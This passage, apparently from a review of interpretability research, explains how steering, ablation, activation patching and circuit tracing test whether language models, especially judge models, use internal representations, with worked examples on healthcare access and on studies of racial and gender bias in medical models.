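If representing access to healthcare takes a group of sparse features, the concept is spread over the dictionary as well as over the activations. Whether that makes it distributed in the sense of Hinton and colleagues depends on what else those features respond to. If ten features responded only to access, the representation would be extended but not distributed. If each feature responded to a range of levels of access, and the ranges overlapped, the features would form a coarse code.

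The third possibility is that the group consists of features with wider uses. The dictionary that contains feature 7410 also has a feature for health insurance and medical coverage, and feature 462 seems to respond to lack of any kind. If a model represented passage D through insurance, surgery and lack, each of these features would also help represent other things, as the lack feature would for a shortage of bread. Access would then be distributed in the full sense, even though each feature had a clear meaning of its own. A rule such as "lower the rating if there is insurance but a lack of surgeons" could use these features, provided that the model also represented which thing was lacking.

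The size of the group depends partly on the autoencoder. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) looked for the features that must change for Gemma 2 2B to place a city in a different country. They used three autoencoders trained on the same layer, each with about 65,000 features. They selected 2,828 features with TopK, 3,654 with Matryoshka and 12,900 with an ordinary ReLU. These sets cover many cities and countries, so they don't give the size of any one concept. But the largest set is more than four times the size of the smallest, even though the model and the task were the same.

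## What shows that a model uses a pattern it contains

Suppose a linear probe can tell from a judge model's activations, with 95% accuracy, whether a passage describes good or poor access to healthcare. A researcher removes the direction the probe relies on. The probe's accuracy drops to 50%, no better than guessing, but the model gives every passage the same rating as before. The model contained a pattern for access, but it apparently contributed nothing to the ratings.

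Such a model is easy to construct. Let one activation, a, be 1 for good access and −1 for poor access, with enough noise that a probe is wrong 5% of the time. Let another, t, be 1 for cheerful texts and −1 for gloomy ones. The model's rating is

rating = 3 + t

Passage A, about the free clinic, is at (1, 1) and gets a 4. Passage B, about the distant doctor, is at (−1, −1) and gets a 2. Setting a to 0 changes neither rating. The ratings look sensible because cheerful passages tend to describe good access. But a passage about a free clinic where the writer's father died is at (1, −1) and gets a 2.

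A language model's pattern for "the patient can't reach a doctor" might affect how the model continues a story without affecting the rating it gives. Training rewards the model for predicting the next word, and this information helps predict how the story continues.

However, an unchanged rating doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the information, because the network may hold a second copy, for instance at another token position. Suppose that a₁ and a₂ both track access and that the rating is 3 plus their sum, with the sum limited to the range from −1 to 1. Passage A has a sum of 2, which the limit reduces to 1, so it gets a 4. If the researcher removes either a₁ or a₂, the sum is 1 and the rating is still 4. Removing both lowers the rating to 3.

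Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, compares this situation to a house that burns down because of a grease fire and a simultaneous lightning strike, either of which would have been enough. Yetman answers that researchers can rerun a model on the same input and remove a different candidate each time. In the example above, they would also have to remove both candidates together, because removing each one separately would give the same result if neither pattern had any effect.

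### Information, use and error

Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

- the pattern carries information about the property,
- the system uses this information to perform its task, and
- the pattern can misrepresent the property, which means that it can be wrong about a particular input.

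Harding gives a test for each. A probe that works on new inputs establishes the first. For the second, a researcher changes the activations so that every plausible probe for the property becomes less certain, while probes for other properties give nearly the same answers as before. The model's output must then get worse "in an expected way". For example, a model might continue "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. If it loses the information that the subject is singular, the two probabilities should move closer together. If it switches to "was" instead, the intervention has disturbed something else. Similarly, removing information about access should bring the ratings of A and B closer together. If both fell to 1, the intervention probably damaged the model in some other way.

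To test for misrepresentation, a researcher can correct the pattern and see whether the output improves. In passage D, insurance covers an operation that no surgeon will do. Suppose a judge gives the passage a 4 and probes detect good access. The researcher changes the pattern until the probes detect poor access. If the rating falls to 2, the judge's mistake came from misrepresenting access, but if it stays at 4, the mistake arose elsewhere. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the conditions to a small network with a part that carries information about whether two faces show the same expression. If this part registers two different inputs as the same and the network then gives the wrong label, it is natural to call that a misrepresentation.

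Yetman accepts versions of the first two conditions but rejects the third. Harding includes the third because representation should explain a system's successes and misrepresentation should explain its failures. Yetman replies that success and failure also depend on how the system uses the representation. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who only takes highways will do fine with a map that gets only the highways right. A judge model could represent access correctly and still give passage A a 1 because it treated 1 as the best rating.

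Harding and Yetman also disagree about whether representation is relative to a task. Harding holds that it is, so the pattern in the thought experiment could represent access when the model continues a story but not when it rates a passage. Yetman objects that this explains too little, since a map of Toronto should help with any trip in the city. Harding's version is more useful for a claim about how a judge model reaches its verdicts, because using the pattern in storytelling would not make that claim true.

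Beckmann and Queloz add two requirements for what a pattern responds to. It should be *sensitive*, responding to the concept in many different forms, and *specific*, responding most strongly to that concept alone. Their main example is a sparse feature that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, but only weakly to other bridges. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum activation and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

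This answer also allows for error. If training has given a feature the function of representing the bridge, its activation in a conversation about something else is a mistake. A feature for poor access to healthcare would need to activate for both the missing bus in B and the surgeons' refusal in D, lower the rating when it does, and stay inactive for the bakery without bread.

### Three interventions

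To test whether a model uses a pattern, researchers change the model's activations during a run. Let h be the activation vector at one layer and token position, and h′ the vector that replaces it.

*Steering* adds a vector:

h′ = h + λ · s

The vector s is often the average difference between activations for texts with and without the concept, and λ scales it. If adding s raises the rating and subtracting it lowers the rating, the later layers respond to that direction. This doesn't establish that the direction determines ratings when the activations are left unchanged.

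*Ablation* removes a component. For a direction u of length 1,

h′ = h − (h · u) · u

If h is (2, 1) and u is (0.6, 0.8), then h · u is 2 and h′ is (0.8, −0.6), which has no component left along u. Many researchers set the component to its average, m, instead of 0, because this usually keeps the vector closer to its normal range:

h′ = h − (h · u − m) · u

If the ratings of good and poor services then move closer together, the model was relying on something along u. If they don't, the model may contain a second copy of the information, or hold it in a form that the researcher didn't remove. Harding points out that a non-linear probe may still succeed after a researcher has repeatedly removed every direction a linear probe can find.

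*Activation patching* copies activations from one run into another. For a source passage A and a target passage B, a researcher can replace the whole vector or only its component along u:

h′(B) = h(A)

h′(B) = h(B) + (h(A) · u − h(B) · u) · u

A convenient measure of a patch's effect is the share of the gap between the two ratings that it closes. If A is rated 4.6 and B is rated 1.4 without the patch, and B is rated 3.0 with it, the share is (3.0 − 1.4) / (4.6 − 1.4) = 0.5. Patching can locate the activations that carry a difference between the passages, but it can't identify that difference if the passages vary in several ways. A and B differ in tone as well as access, so a better source for A would be the same sentence with "charges $900". Harding notes the further assumption that the model represents the source passage correctly.

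Each method needs a control:

| Method | Result that suggests use | Other possible cause | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Adding the access vector raises ratings | Any push of that size raises them | Random vectors of equal length, and a vector for cheerfulness |
| Ablation | Good and poor services get similar ratings | General damage to the model | Random changes of equal size, and tests of unrelated abilities |
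| Patching | B's rating moves toward A's | The passages differ in tone or length | A source with the same tone and length but poor access |

"Equal size" has to mean the size of the change in the activations. If h · u is 20 for the access direction and 2 for a random one, removing the access direction moves the vector ten times as far. A fair control would subtract a random vector of length 20. In the experiment with emotion dimensions and tweets, most of the apparent effect disappeared after the researchers matched the sizes. One random vector is also too few. If a hundred random vectors each shift the rating by at most 0.1 and the access vector shifts it by 0.8, general disturbance is an unlikely explanation.

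### Patching a patient's gender and race

No study has applied all these tests to access to healthcare. The closest studies concern the patients themselves. In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) asked OLMo-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to write short descriptions of typical patients. The patient was a woman in 98% of the descriptions for sarcoidosis, while women make up about 64% of people with the disease in the United States. For multiple sclerosis, the figures were 94% and about 76%.

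To find where the model stored gender, the researchers ran it on "The patient is Male" and recorded the output of the MLP blocks at the word "Male". They copied this output into the vignette prompt, trying one layer and one token at a time, and calculated

rewrite score = (p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of "Male" before the patch and p* the probability after it. A rise from 0.10 to 0.55 scores 0.5. On average over six diseases, the effect was concentrated at layer 18, at the last piece of the disease's name.

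Copying the activations for "Male" at their original strength did not change the patient's gender in the vignettes. At twice the strength or more, every vignette described a man, and the text stayed about as fluent as before, according to a second language model. Activations from the word "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer worked just as well. Outside medicine, they changed "she" to "he" in 25 of 26 sentences about professions such as nursing. This is good evidence of a general pattern for maleness that affects what the model writes. By contrast, activations from "preeclampsia", a complication of pregnancy, changed men to women at their original strength, raising the share of women in vignettes about colon cancer from 8% to 96%.

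Race was more complicated. Patches affected it both at layer 4 and around layers 18 to 20. The model made most of its hepatitis B patients Asian, and the researchers tried to change this to three other groups. The table gives the share of vignettes with the intended race after patching one layer at its original strength, one layer with amplification (the better of two strengths), or up to eleven neighboring layers together:

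| Intended race | Layer 4 | Layer 4, amplified | Around layer 4 | Layer 19 | Layer 19, amplified | Around layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| White | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Hispanic | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

Ahsan and colleagues conclude that race is somewhat more distributed than gender. That is a fair summary of the averages, but the results vary by patient group and layer. For Hispanic patients, patching layer 4 alone was enough, even without amplification. Patching layer 19 alone had little effect, but patching it together with the layer on either side was enough. For white patients, no setting reached two thirds.

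The researchers also tested whether patching changed the model's predictions, using 1,000 hospital records of women with anxiety. They replaced words that revealed gender with "patient" and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. This time they patched the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at layer 18 for gender and layer 20 for race, and doubled the patch's strength. Averaged over four wordings of the question, the model predicted depression risk 3.5 percentage points more often with the female patch than with the male one (±2.2), and 8.25 points more often with the Black patch than with the white one (±5.8). Stating the patient's gender or race in the prompt gave differences in the same direction, of 3.6 and 4.3 points respectively.

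The agreement with ordinary prompts makes it less likely that the patches merely disrupted the model. Comparing a male patch with a female one also controls for some of the general disruption, but Ahsan and colleagues report no test with random vectors of equal size. They studied only one model. The depression experiment used the residual stream, which contains the output of all earlier blocks, so it provides no evidence that the MLP block at layer 18 was responsible for the predictions.

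### Steering with a feature for Black patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, looked for sparse features associated with race in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used hospital discharge summaries from patients who described themselves as Black or white. Only 4.3% of the summaries mentioned race. They used regression to find the features that best predicted a patient's race, and in both models the most predictive feature responded to references to African Americans. In a randomly chosen pair of one Black and one white patient, this feature is higher for the Black patient 63% of the time in the smaller model and 72% in the larger one.

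The feature also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to words about cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. Its label on Neuronpedia would not have revealed this. Other labels there also failed in medical texts. For example, a feature labeled as being about vehicle repairs responded to heart valve replacements.

To test whether the feature affected the output, the researchers raised its strength while the models read 500 hospital records and judged whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. They did the same with features for white patients.

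| Model | Change in share of "yes" answers, Black feature | Change in share of "yes" answers, white feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.51 | −0.01 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.80 | +0.09 |

The models' explanations never mentioned race as a reason. The white feature is a better control than a random vector because it also changed the race the models stated, in at least 80% of cases. But the size of the effect needs some caution because Ahsan and Wallace chose the steering strength on 100 other records, using a score that divided the share of "yes" answers by a measure of how garbled the text was. This score favors settings that produce many "yes" answers.

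Removing the feature gave a different picture. In vignettes, it had a clear effect:

| Vignettes about | Share of Black patients before | After removing the feature | After an instruction to avoid stereotypes instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse (2B) | 88% | 46% | 64% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy (2B) | 85% | 52% | 71% |
| Uterine fibroids (9B) | 99% | 73% | 84% |

Part of the drop after removing the feature could come from the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activations. Running the model on the reconstructed activations with the feature left in place would show whether it does.

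Ahsan and Wallace then tested more realistic tasks, such as deciding from a patient's record whether the patient was at risk of fibroids or should get pain medication. They compared versions of each case that differed only in the patient's stated race. Race affected the answers in all five combinations of task and model. This time the researchers removed every feature they had identified as related to race, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger one. This changed the gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" by at most 2.9%. The difference between Black and white patients shrank slightly in two of the five cases, for example from 0.51 to 0.46 for fibroids, and stayed the same in the other three.

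This resembles the thought experiment, except that the ratings there might not depend on access at all, whereas these answers demonstrably depended on race. The model must therefore have used information about race that the removed features didn't carry, or that other parts of the network could replace. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that the representation of race may be concentrated in simple tasks but more dispersed and mixed with medical concepts in realistic ones. The autoencoders may also have missed part of the model's representation. In either case, steering had made the models' ordinary answers appear to depend on this feature much more than they did.

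Researchers therefore have to measure case by case how distributed a concept is. Even within one model, how distributed race was depended on the layer and on which race the researchers wanted the model to produce. In the Gemma models, it also seemed to depend on the task. Results for gender are a particularly poor guide to how distributed the concept of access to healthcare is, because "male" is a single common word and access is a relation between a patient and a service.

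### Steering that works only on average

Steering often fails on individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering in Llama 2 7B on 36 sets of two-choice questions about behaviors and attitudes. They measured how much it changed the logit of the intended answer minus the logit of the other answer. Steering raised this difference on average, but lowered it for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across the sets.

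By contrast, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, describe steering with a very regular formula. If p is the probability of the intended answer and m is the steering strength,

ln(p / (1 − p)) after steering = ln(p / (1 − p)) before steering + a · m

where a is a constant for the model and concept. If a · m is 2, a probability of 0.50 rises to 0.88 and one of 0.95 rises to 0.99. Together with a term for the number of examples in the prompt, the formula predicted the behavior of Llama 3.1 8B in five sets of questions about personality and outlook almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98 on data they had not used for fitting).

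The two findings are compatible because Bigelow and colleagues fitted their formula to averages. If steering shifts the answers to two questions by 2 and the answer to a third by −1, the average shift is 1, even though one answer moved the wrong way. A test on a judge model should therefore report how many passages' ratings moved in the expected direction, as well as the average change.

Braun and colleagues found that steering worked best when the differences between paired examples all pointed in a similar direction and the two groups of activations were well separated. In the longer *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025), Braun attributes the failures to behaviors that a single straight direction approximates poorly. On this view, a failed steering experiment is weak evidence that a model doesn't use a concept, since the concept may have a curved or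 fragmented form. Bigelow and colleagues offer a similar explanation for models in which steering had no clear effect, but add that such a model may not represent the concept at all. The evidence doesn't show which explanation is right for a given concept, and the reliability experiments cover only one fairly old model.

### Activations that never occur naturally

A more basic worry is that an intervention can put the network in a state it never enters by itself, where training did not determine what should happen. Setting the Golden Gate feature to ten times its maximum is an extreme case, but the male patches in OLMo also worked only after amplification. Bigelow and colleagues found that their formula held only for a limited range of strengths. They think it fails elsewhere because the activations leave the region where the model's representation has a meaning. Harding adds that an unusual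 activation in an early layer can have increasingly strange effects as later layers process it.

Researchers can reduce the problem by using the weakest intervention that has an effect, by copying activations from real passages at their original strength, and by checking that the output remains fluent. Harding also suggests examining the effect on the next layer's predictions before looking at the final output. Random vectors of equal size help to detect general damage, but a meaningful direction could still activate a part of the network that neither random vectors nor real passages activate.

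Patching along a single direction can cause this. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda called the problem an "interpretability illusion" in 2023. Suppose a layer has two activations. The first is 1 for good access and −1 for poor access, but no later layer uses it. The second, a dormant path, is 0 for every real passage, but raising it would raise the rating by twice as much. Passage A is at (1, 0) and B is at (−1, 0), and B gets a rating of 1 because of other parts of the network.

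A researcher now patches B with A's component along u = (0.71, 0.71), a direction halfway between the two axes. A's component is 0.71 and B's is −0.71, so the patch adds 1.41 · u, or (1, 1). This moves B from (−1, 0) to (0, 1) and raises its rating from 1 to 3. The direction u passes two tests even though the model never uses this layer's information about access. It distinguishes good access from poor access, and patching it changes the rating in the expected way. The rating changes because the patch converts the difference between A and B in the unused activation into a change in the dormant one.

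Copying A's whole vector into B exposes the illusion in this example, because B moves to (1, 0) and its rating stays at 1. A direction is suspicious if copying it has a large effect but copying the whole layer has none. But this comparison is not decisive in a real network, because copying the whole layer also transfers other information that could cancel out a real effect.

It would also be wrong to reject a direction just because part of it is unused. Because of how the later weights are arranged, any direction can be split into a part that affects later layers and a part that doesn't. A direction should be judged by whether the part that affects later layers also differs between good and poor access in ordinary passages. In the example, that part is always 0. If it were 0.3 for good access and −0.3 for poor access, the layer would contribute to the ratings, and the patch along u would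 only exaggerate how much. The line between an exaggeration and an illusion is partly a matter of judgment.

### Explanations that fit the same interventions

Even flawless interventions can leave several explanations standing. Suppose that researchers have found patterns for affordability and availability in a judge model, each with a value of 0 or 1, and that they patch them in every combination. The rating is high only if both are 1. One explanation is that the model takes the lower of the two values, as the "weakest link" view of access would suggest. Another is that it multiplies them:

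| Affordability | Availability | Lower value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Researchers can't distinguish these procedures using the first four rows, however often they repeat those rows. They can using the last row, but only if the model represents and responds to intermediate values. Otherwise, the two descriptions make the same predictions for every state the model can enter.

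It can be just as hard to tell what a pattern represents. A pattern that raises ratings when researchers add it and lowers them when they remove it might represent good access, cheerful wording or a satisfied patient. Harding recommends testing on passages that have some of these properties but not others, and checking that probes for the other properties still give the same results after the intervention.

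Yetman argues that such difficulties don't justify abandoning interventions, because every science that relies on them has to deal with overlapping and redundant causes, including neuroscience when researchers stimulate parts of the brain. That is a good defense of the method, but it doesn't show that a particular experiment has found the right explanation, and there may not always be one. Harding accepts that there may be no fact about whether a pattern represents access or cheerfulness if no intervention can change what it indicates about access without also changing what it indicates about cheerfulness.

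## How a verdict is computed inside a judging model

The experiments on patients' gender and race tested whether a chosen concept affected the output. Researchers can also start from the rating and trace back which parts of the network produced it, without deciding in advance what those parts represent. The result is a *circuit*, a small set of attention heads and MLP blocks, and the connections between them, that accounts for some behavior. Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in five open models: Gemma 3 (12 and 27 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 and 14 billion), and Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

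### Tracing the connections behind a rating

The models gave ratings from 1 to 5 on five tasks: how grammatical a sentence is, how consistent a hypothesis is with a premise (entailment), how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's response is, and how positive a Yelp review is. For each task, the researchers paired texts that had the same number of tokens but opposite correct answers, such as a five-star and a one-star review, and put them into the same prompt. Passages A (the free clinic) and B (the distant doctor) could form such a pair for access to healthcare if their token counts matched.

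A connection runs from one component, the sender, to a later component that reads its output, the receiver. The researchers estimated the importance of each connection with the formula

score = m · (S₁ − S₂) · g

where S₁ and S₂ are the sender's outputs for the two texts, and g lists how fast the expected rating changes with each number the receiver gets. The factor m is 1 or −1, depending on which text has the higher rating, so that scores from different pairs don't cancel out. Suppose that S₁ − S₂ is (0.5, −0.2), g is (2, 1) and m is 1. The score is 0.5 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.8, so replacing S₂ with S₁ on this connection should raise the expected rating by about 0.8. For connections between different tokens, the formula also includes the attention weight.

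The estimate assumes that effects grow linearly, which is only roughly true. But it is much faster than testing each connection separately, which would take far too long for the roughly 1.46 million candidate connections in the Gemma 3 12B grammar task.

To check the estimates, the researchers ran each model on the second text of a pair and restored the highest-scoring connections to the values they had on the first text. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections closed nearly all of the gap in expected rating for the median pair. In Gemma 3 12B, 25 connections closed 96% of the gap for entailment, and 100 closed 95% for grammar. In Gemma 3 27B, five connections were enough for helpfulness. Restoring random connections had almost no effect.

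The other four combinations didn't fit this pattern. In Gemma 3 12B, the top 200 connections recovered almost none of the signal for helpfulness or Yelp reviews. In Llama 3.1, recovery was slower than in other models for entailment and never exceeded about 40% for Yelp reviews.

The circuit's 200 connections carry the difference between a good text and a bad one. These results don't show that the connections can judge a text on their own, because the rest of the network keeps running during the test, processing the prompt and supplying everything the two texts have in common.

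### A shared evaluator and separate output stages

The researchers also asked for the same judgments as labels, such as "Yes" or "No", and traced a second circuit for each task. They called the overlap between the rating circuit and the label circuit the *latent evaluator*. The parts that belong to only one circuit, the *task formatters*, turn the judgment into a digit or a word. Of the 17 attention heads the researchers analyzed in Gemma 3 12B's two grammar circuits, three belonged to both circuits and 14 to only one.

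Rating circuits for different tasks also overlap. In Gemma 3 12B, the circuits for grammar and entailment shared 61% of the components that appeared in either, and those for grammar and helpfulness shared 49%. The overlap was mostly in the middle and late layers. The circuits shared a smaller fraction of their connections, 16% to 42%, but random sets would have shared at most about 7%.

This split could explain why Gemma 3 12B rated the sentences about the boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5 for similarity but answered "No" to the yes-or-no question. Suppose the shared evaluator produces a signal between 0 and 1, which is 0.5 for this pair. An output stage that divides the range into five equal parts would produce a 3, and one that requires at least 0.6 for "Yes" would produce "No". Both answers would then come from the same judgment, converted differently. They may not conflict at all,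 since 3 is the middle of the scale.

To test whether the evaluator carries the judgment across formats, the researchers recorded its activations while a model gave a text a high rating. They then copied them into a run in which the model was about to give a negative label. The table shows how often this changed the answer to "Yes" or its equivalent, in percent:

| Model | Grammar | Entailment | Similarity | Yelp reviews | Helpfulness |
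|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100 | 99 | 100 | 66 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 92 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 4 | not reported | 0 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 | 4 | 50 | 0 | 8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 | 1 | 97 | 1 | 5 |

The result for Qwen2.5 7B is impressive, but the transfer changed more than half of the answers in only 7 of 24 combinations. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to output stages that don't respond to the copied pattern. They add that for entailment, the signal has to compete among three possible labels. They also acknowledge that in these cases the evaluator's pattern might itself depend on the format, which would undermine the idea of a format-independent judgment.

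Steering gave a similarly mixed result. The researchers calculated the average difference between the evaluator's activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences and added twice this difference while the models rated entailment. The average rating rose from 2.75 to 4.94 in Qwen2.5 7B and from 3.32 to 4.98 in Llama 3.1. As a control, the researchers added random vectors of equal length in Gemma 3 12B, which lowered ratings. But adding a direction from yes-or-no judgments of similarity didn't raise the 1-to-5 ratings of the same kind of sentence pairs much in any model. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average fell from 2.86 to 2.08.

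A direction for "the answer is a high number" would also work for any subject but only when the answer is a number. There is some evidence against this explanation. The activations copied from high ratings in Qwen2.5 7B led to "Yes" and never to "5". When the researchers translated the evaluator's directions into vocabulary, the top words included "confirm", "identical" and "perfectly", although such translations don't show what later layers do with a direction. A judgment shared between formats is therefore well supported in Qwen2.5 7B and plausible but unproven in the other four models.

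### Removing the evaluator

If the evaluator is specific to judging, removing it should damage judgments much more than general knowledge. The researchers set the outputs of its heads and MLP blocks to zero and gave the models five knowledge tests. As a control, they removed equally many random heads and MLP blocks from outside the evaluator, in three trials. These are the scores on two of the tests, in percent:

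| Model | Parts removed | Clinical knowledge | After random removal | Checking claims | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10 | 78 → 48 | 20 | 82 → 84 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 76 → 47 | 22 | 79 → 48 | 49 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7 | 79 → 18 | 56 | 81 → 80 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 88 → 85 | 63 | 87 → 81 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3 | 79 → 82 | 80 | 83 → 83 | 81 |

In four of the models, removing the evaluator generally damaged knowledge no more than removing random parts did, and often much less. Removing it still lowered the clinical knowledge scores of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 by about 30 points each. In Gemma 3 27B, random removal did no damage either, so the comparison provides little information about that model.

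A different experiment provides the evidence that judgment depends on the evaluator. The researchers replaced the activations on the evaluator's connections, one after another, with values from the opposite text. Judgments stayed fairly stable up to a certain number of replacements and then collapsed. For entailment, replacing the single most important connection was often enough. They report no random control for this experiment, so the study doesn't directly compare how much judgment suffers when the evaluator is removed and when other parts of the same size are removed.

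Gemma 3 12B is the clear exception. Its clinical knowledge score fell to 18%, far below the control, and removing only the three attention heads in its evaluator reduced it to 63%. Feldhus and colleagues call judging and knowledge *entangled* in this model. They also asked the models to complete simple statements of fact, which doesn't require judging a proposed answer. On this task, removing the evaluator left both Gemma models less accurate than the control did. The larger model's accuracy fell from 59% to 46%, compared with 62% after random removal.

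The separation is incomplete even in Qwen2.5 7B. The circuit this model uses to check factual claims includes 49% to 64% of its evaluator, depending on the number of examples; in Gemma 3 12B, the range is 78% to 92%. This makes sense if checking a claim is a kind of judgment, but then the evaluator may be a general mechanism for comparing and deciding rather than one for assessing quality. Rating access to healthcare would probably also draw on knowledge, because a judge can't rate passage D correctly without knowing that insurance is of little use if no surgeon accepts it.

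### From an altered word to a rating

A circuit shows which parts of a model matter, but the order of the steps is easier to see when the texts differ by a single word. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) used GPT-4o to plant one error in each of a large number of news summaries. They studied Themis and Prometheus, two open 32-layer models trained specifically as judges. For each of eight kinds of error, they drew 200 pairs of clean and altered summaries, and repeated this with three random samples. They then copied activations from the clean run into the altered one to see where this restored the original rating.

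Early MLP blocks, in layers 0 to 5, registered the error at the altered word. Attention near that word also involved the next two or three tokens when a preposition was wrong, which fits a check of the surrounding grammar. When a name or number was wrong, this attention concentrated on the altered word, perhaps because the judge has to compare that word with the article.

Attention then carried the signal to the last position of the prompt, mainly in layers 13 to 15. After that, most of the computation happened in MLP blocks. In Themis, restoring a single MLP block at the last position had an average effect of 0.01 below layer 15 but more than 0.1 above it, on a scale where 1 means a complete return to the clean result.

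To find out at which layer the rating settled, Vasava and Jiang used the *logit lens*, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers. The probability of the five rating digits was almost zero until about layer 22, then rose steeply. They place the transition at layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus for every kind of error. The layers were the same for a second collection of much shorter summaries.

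However, the model may reach its verdict at an earlier layer than the one where its rating becomes readable. When all five digits have near-zero probability, the unembedding matrix can't yet translate the residual stream into a digit, but the judgment could already be there in another form. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) compared where the verdict forms with where it becomes readable in judges choosing between two answers. Copying activations could first reverse the verdict at a median of 58% of the network's depth, while a lens could first read it at 91%. When judges scored one answer against a rubric, the verdict formed later, at 90% to 100% of the depth, so the gap may be smaller for ratings like those of Themis. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten points in each network.

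Most of this process exists before a model is trained as a judge. Vasava and Jiang repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, the base model of Themis. It had the same attention band around layer 13, and its rating settled at layer 28. The division between the two stages was much weaker, because the MLP blocks below layer 15 already contributed noticeably at the last position. The base model also changed its rating for only about 39% of the altered summaries. Training as a judge seems to have sharpened the process, at least in Themis. Vasava and Jiang didn't test the base model of Prometheus.

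An earlier paper, *How do Large Language Models Understand Relevance?* (Liu, Mao and Wen, 2025), found a similar order in a different task, judging whether a document answers a query. In Llama 3.1 8B, early layers processed the document and query, middle layers incorporated the instruction, and a few attention heads in later layers controlled the form of the answer. The order was similar in Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, and when the model compared two documents.

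Liu and colleagues found that replacing heads close to the output lowered the model's score more than replacing those that read the document. They replaced the outputs of selected heads with their averages and measured the F1 score, which accounts for both missed answers and false alarms and was about 0.5 for guessing. The full model scored 0.91. Replacing the 20 heads with the largest effects at the last position lowered this to 0.55, while replacing the 20 with the largest effects at the document's tokens lowered it only to 0.90. Replacing 80 heads chosen from all positions lowered it to 0.47, but replacing 80 random heads made no difference. The researchers suggest that other components hold copies of what the model has read. They don't claim that the heads they found are enough to judge relevance.

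### The severity of different errors

Each summary had only one error, but Themis and Prometheus responded differently to different kinds of error. The examples below alter an invented sentence, "The clinic opened last May and treats its patients for free." The last column gives the rating Themis typically settled on for summaries with that kind of error.

| Kind of error | Example | Rating |
|---|---|---|
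| Wrong name or noun | "The bakery opened last May" | 2 |
| Opposite or negation | "The clinic closed last May" | 2 |
| Wrong number or date | "The clinic opened last June" | 3 |
| Wrong reference | "treats her patients" | 3 |
| Wrong preposition | "at free" | 3 |
| Spelling | "The clinc" | 3 |
| Word order | "opened May last" | 3 |
| Wrong tense | "The clinic opens last May" | 4 |

Prometheus was more extreme, settling at 1 for wrong names and opposites and at 4 for most other errors. Both judges therefore penalized grammar slips less than the errors that most change what a summary claims, as most people would.

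The table makes language errors look more serious than they usually were, because Vasava and Jiang analyzed only summaries whose rating changed. Planted language errors shifted the expected rating by at least 0.05 in roughly 25% to 40% of cases, and planted content errors did so in 50% to 70%. Most spelling mistakes probably had little or no effect.

Ratings for single errors don't show how a judge combines them, even if the resulting scale of severity looks like a set of weights. Suppose a clean summary gets a 5, a wrong name lowers it to 2 and a wrong tense lowers it to 4. If a summary has both errors, a judge that adds penalties would give it 5 − 3 − 1 = 1, while a judge that goes by the worst error would give it a 2. Vasava and Jiang didn't test summaries with several kinds of error.

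Individual attention heads seem to have opposing effects on the rating. In Themis, 30% of the heads whose removal had a noticeable effect were in layers 10 and 11, which contain 6% of all heads. Removing some of them moved the rating of an altered summary back toward that of the clean summary, and removing others moved it further away. This is more like Smolensky's picture of many soft constraints that can outweigh each other than a single test for errors.

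### How much a circuit depends on the method

Different methods can find different circuits for the same behavior. Feldhus and colleagues compared their method with ACDC, an older one that tests connections by removing them one at a time. For entailment, the two methods' circuits shared only 3% of their connections in Qwen2.5 7B and 2% in Gemma 3 12B, though this was about ten times the overlap expected by chance. The circuits shared more of their components (16% and 31%). The comparison used only ten pairs of prompts because ACDC is slow. A close variant of Feldhus and colleagues' method produced circuits much more like those from the original, but the two versions share most of their assumptions.

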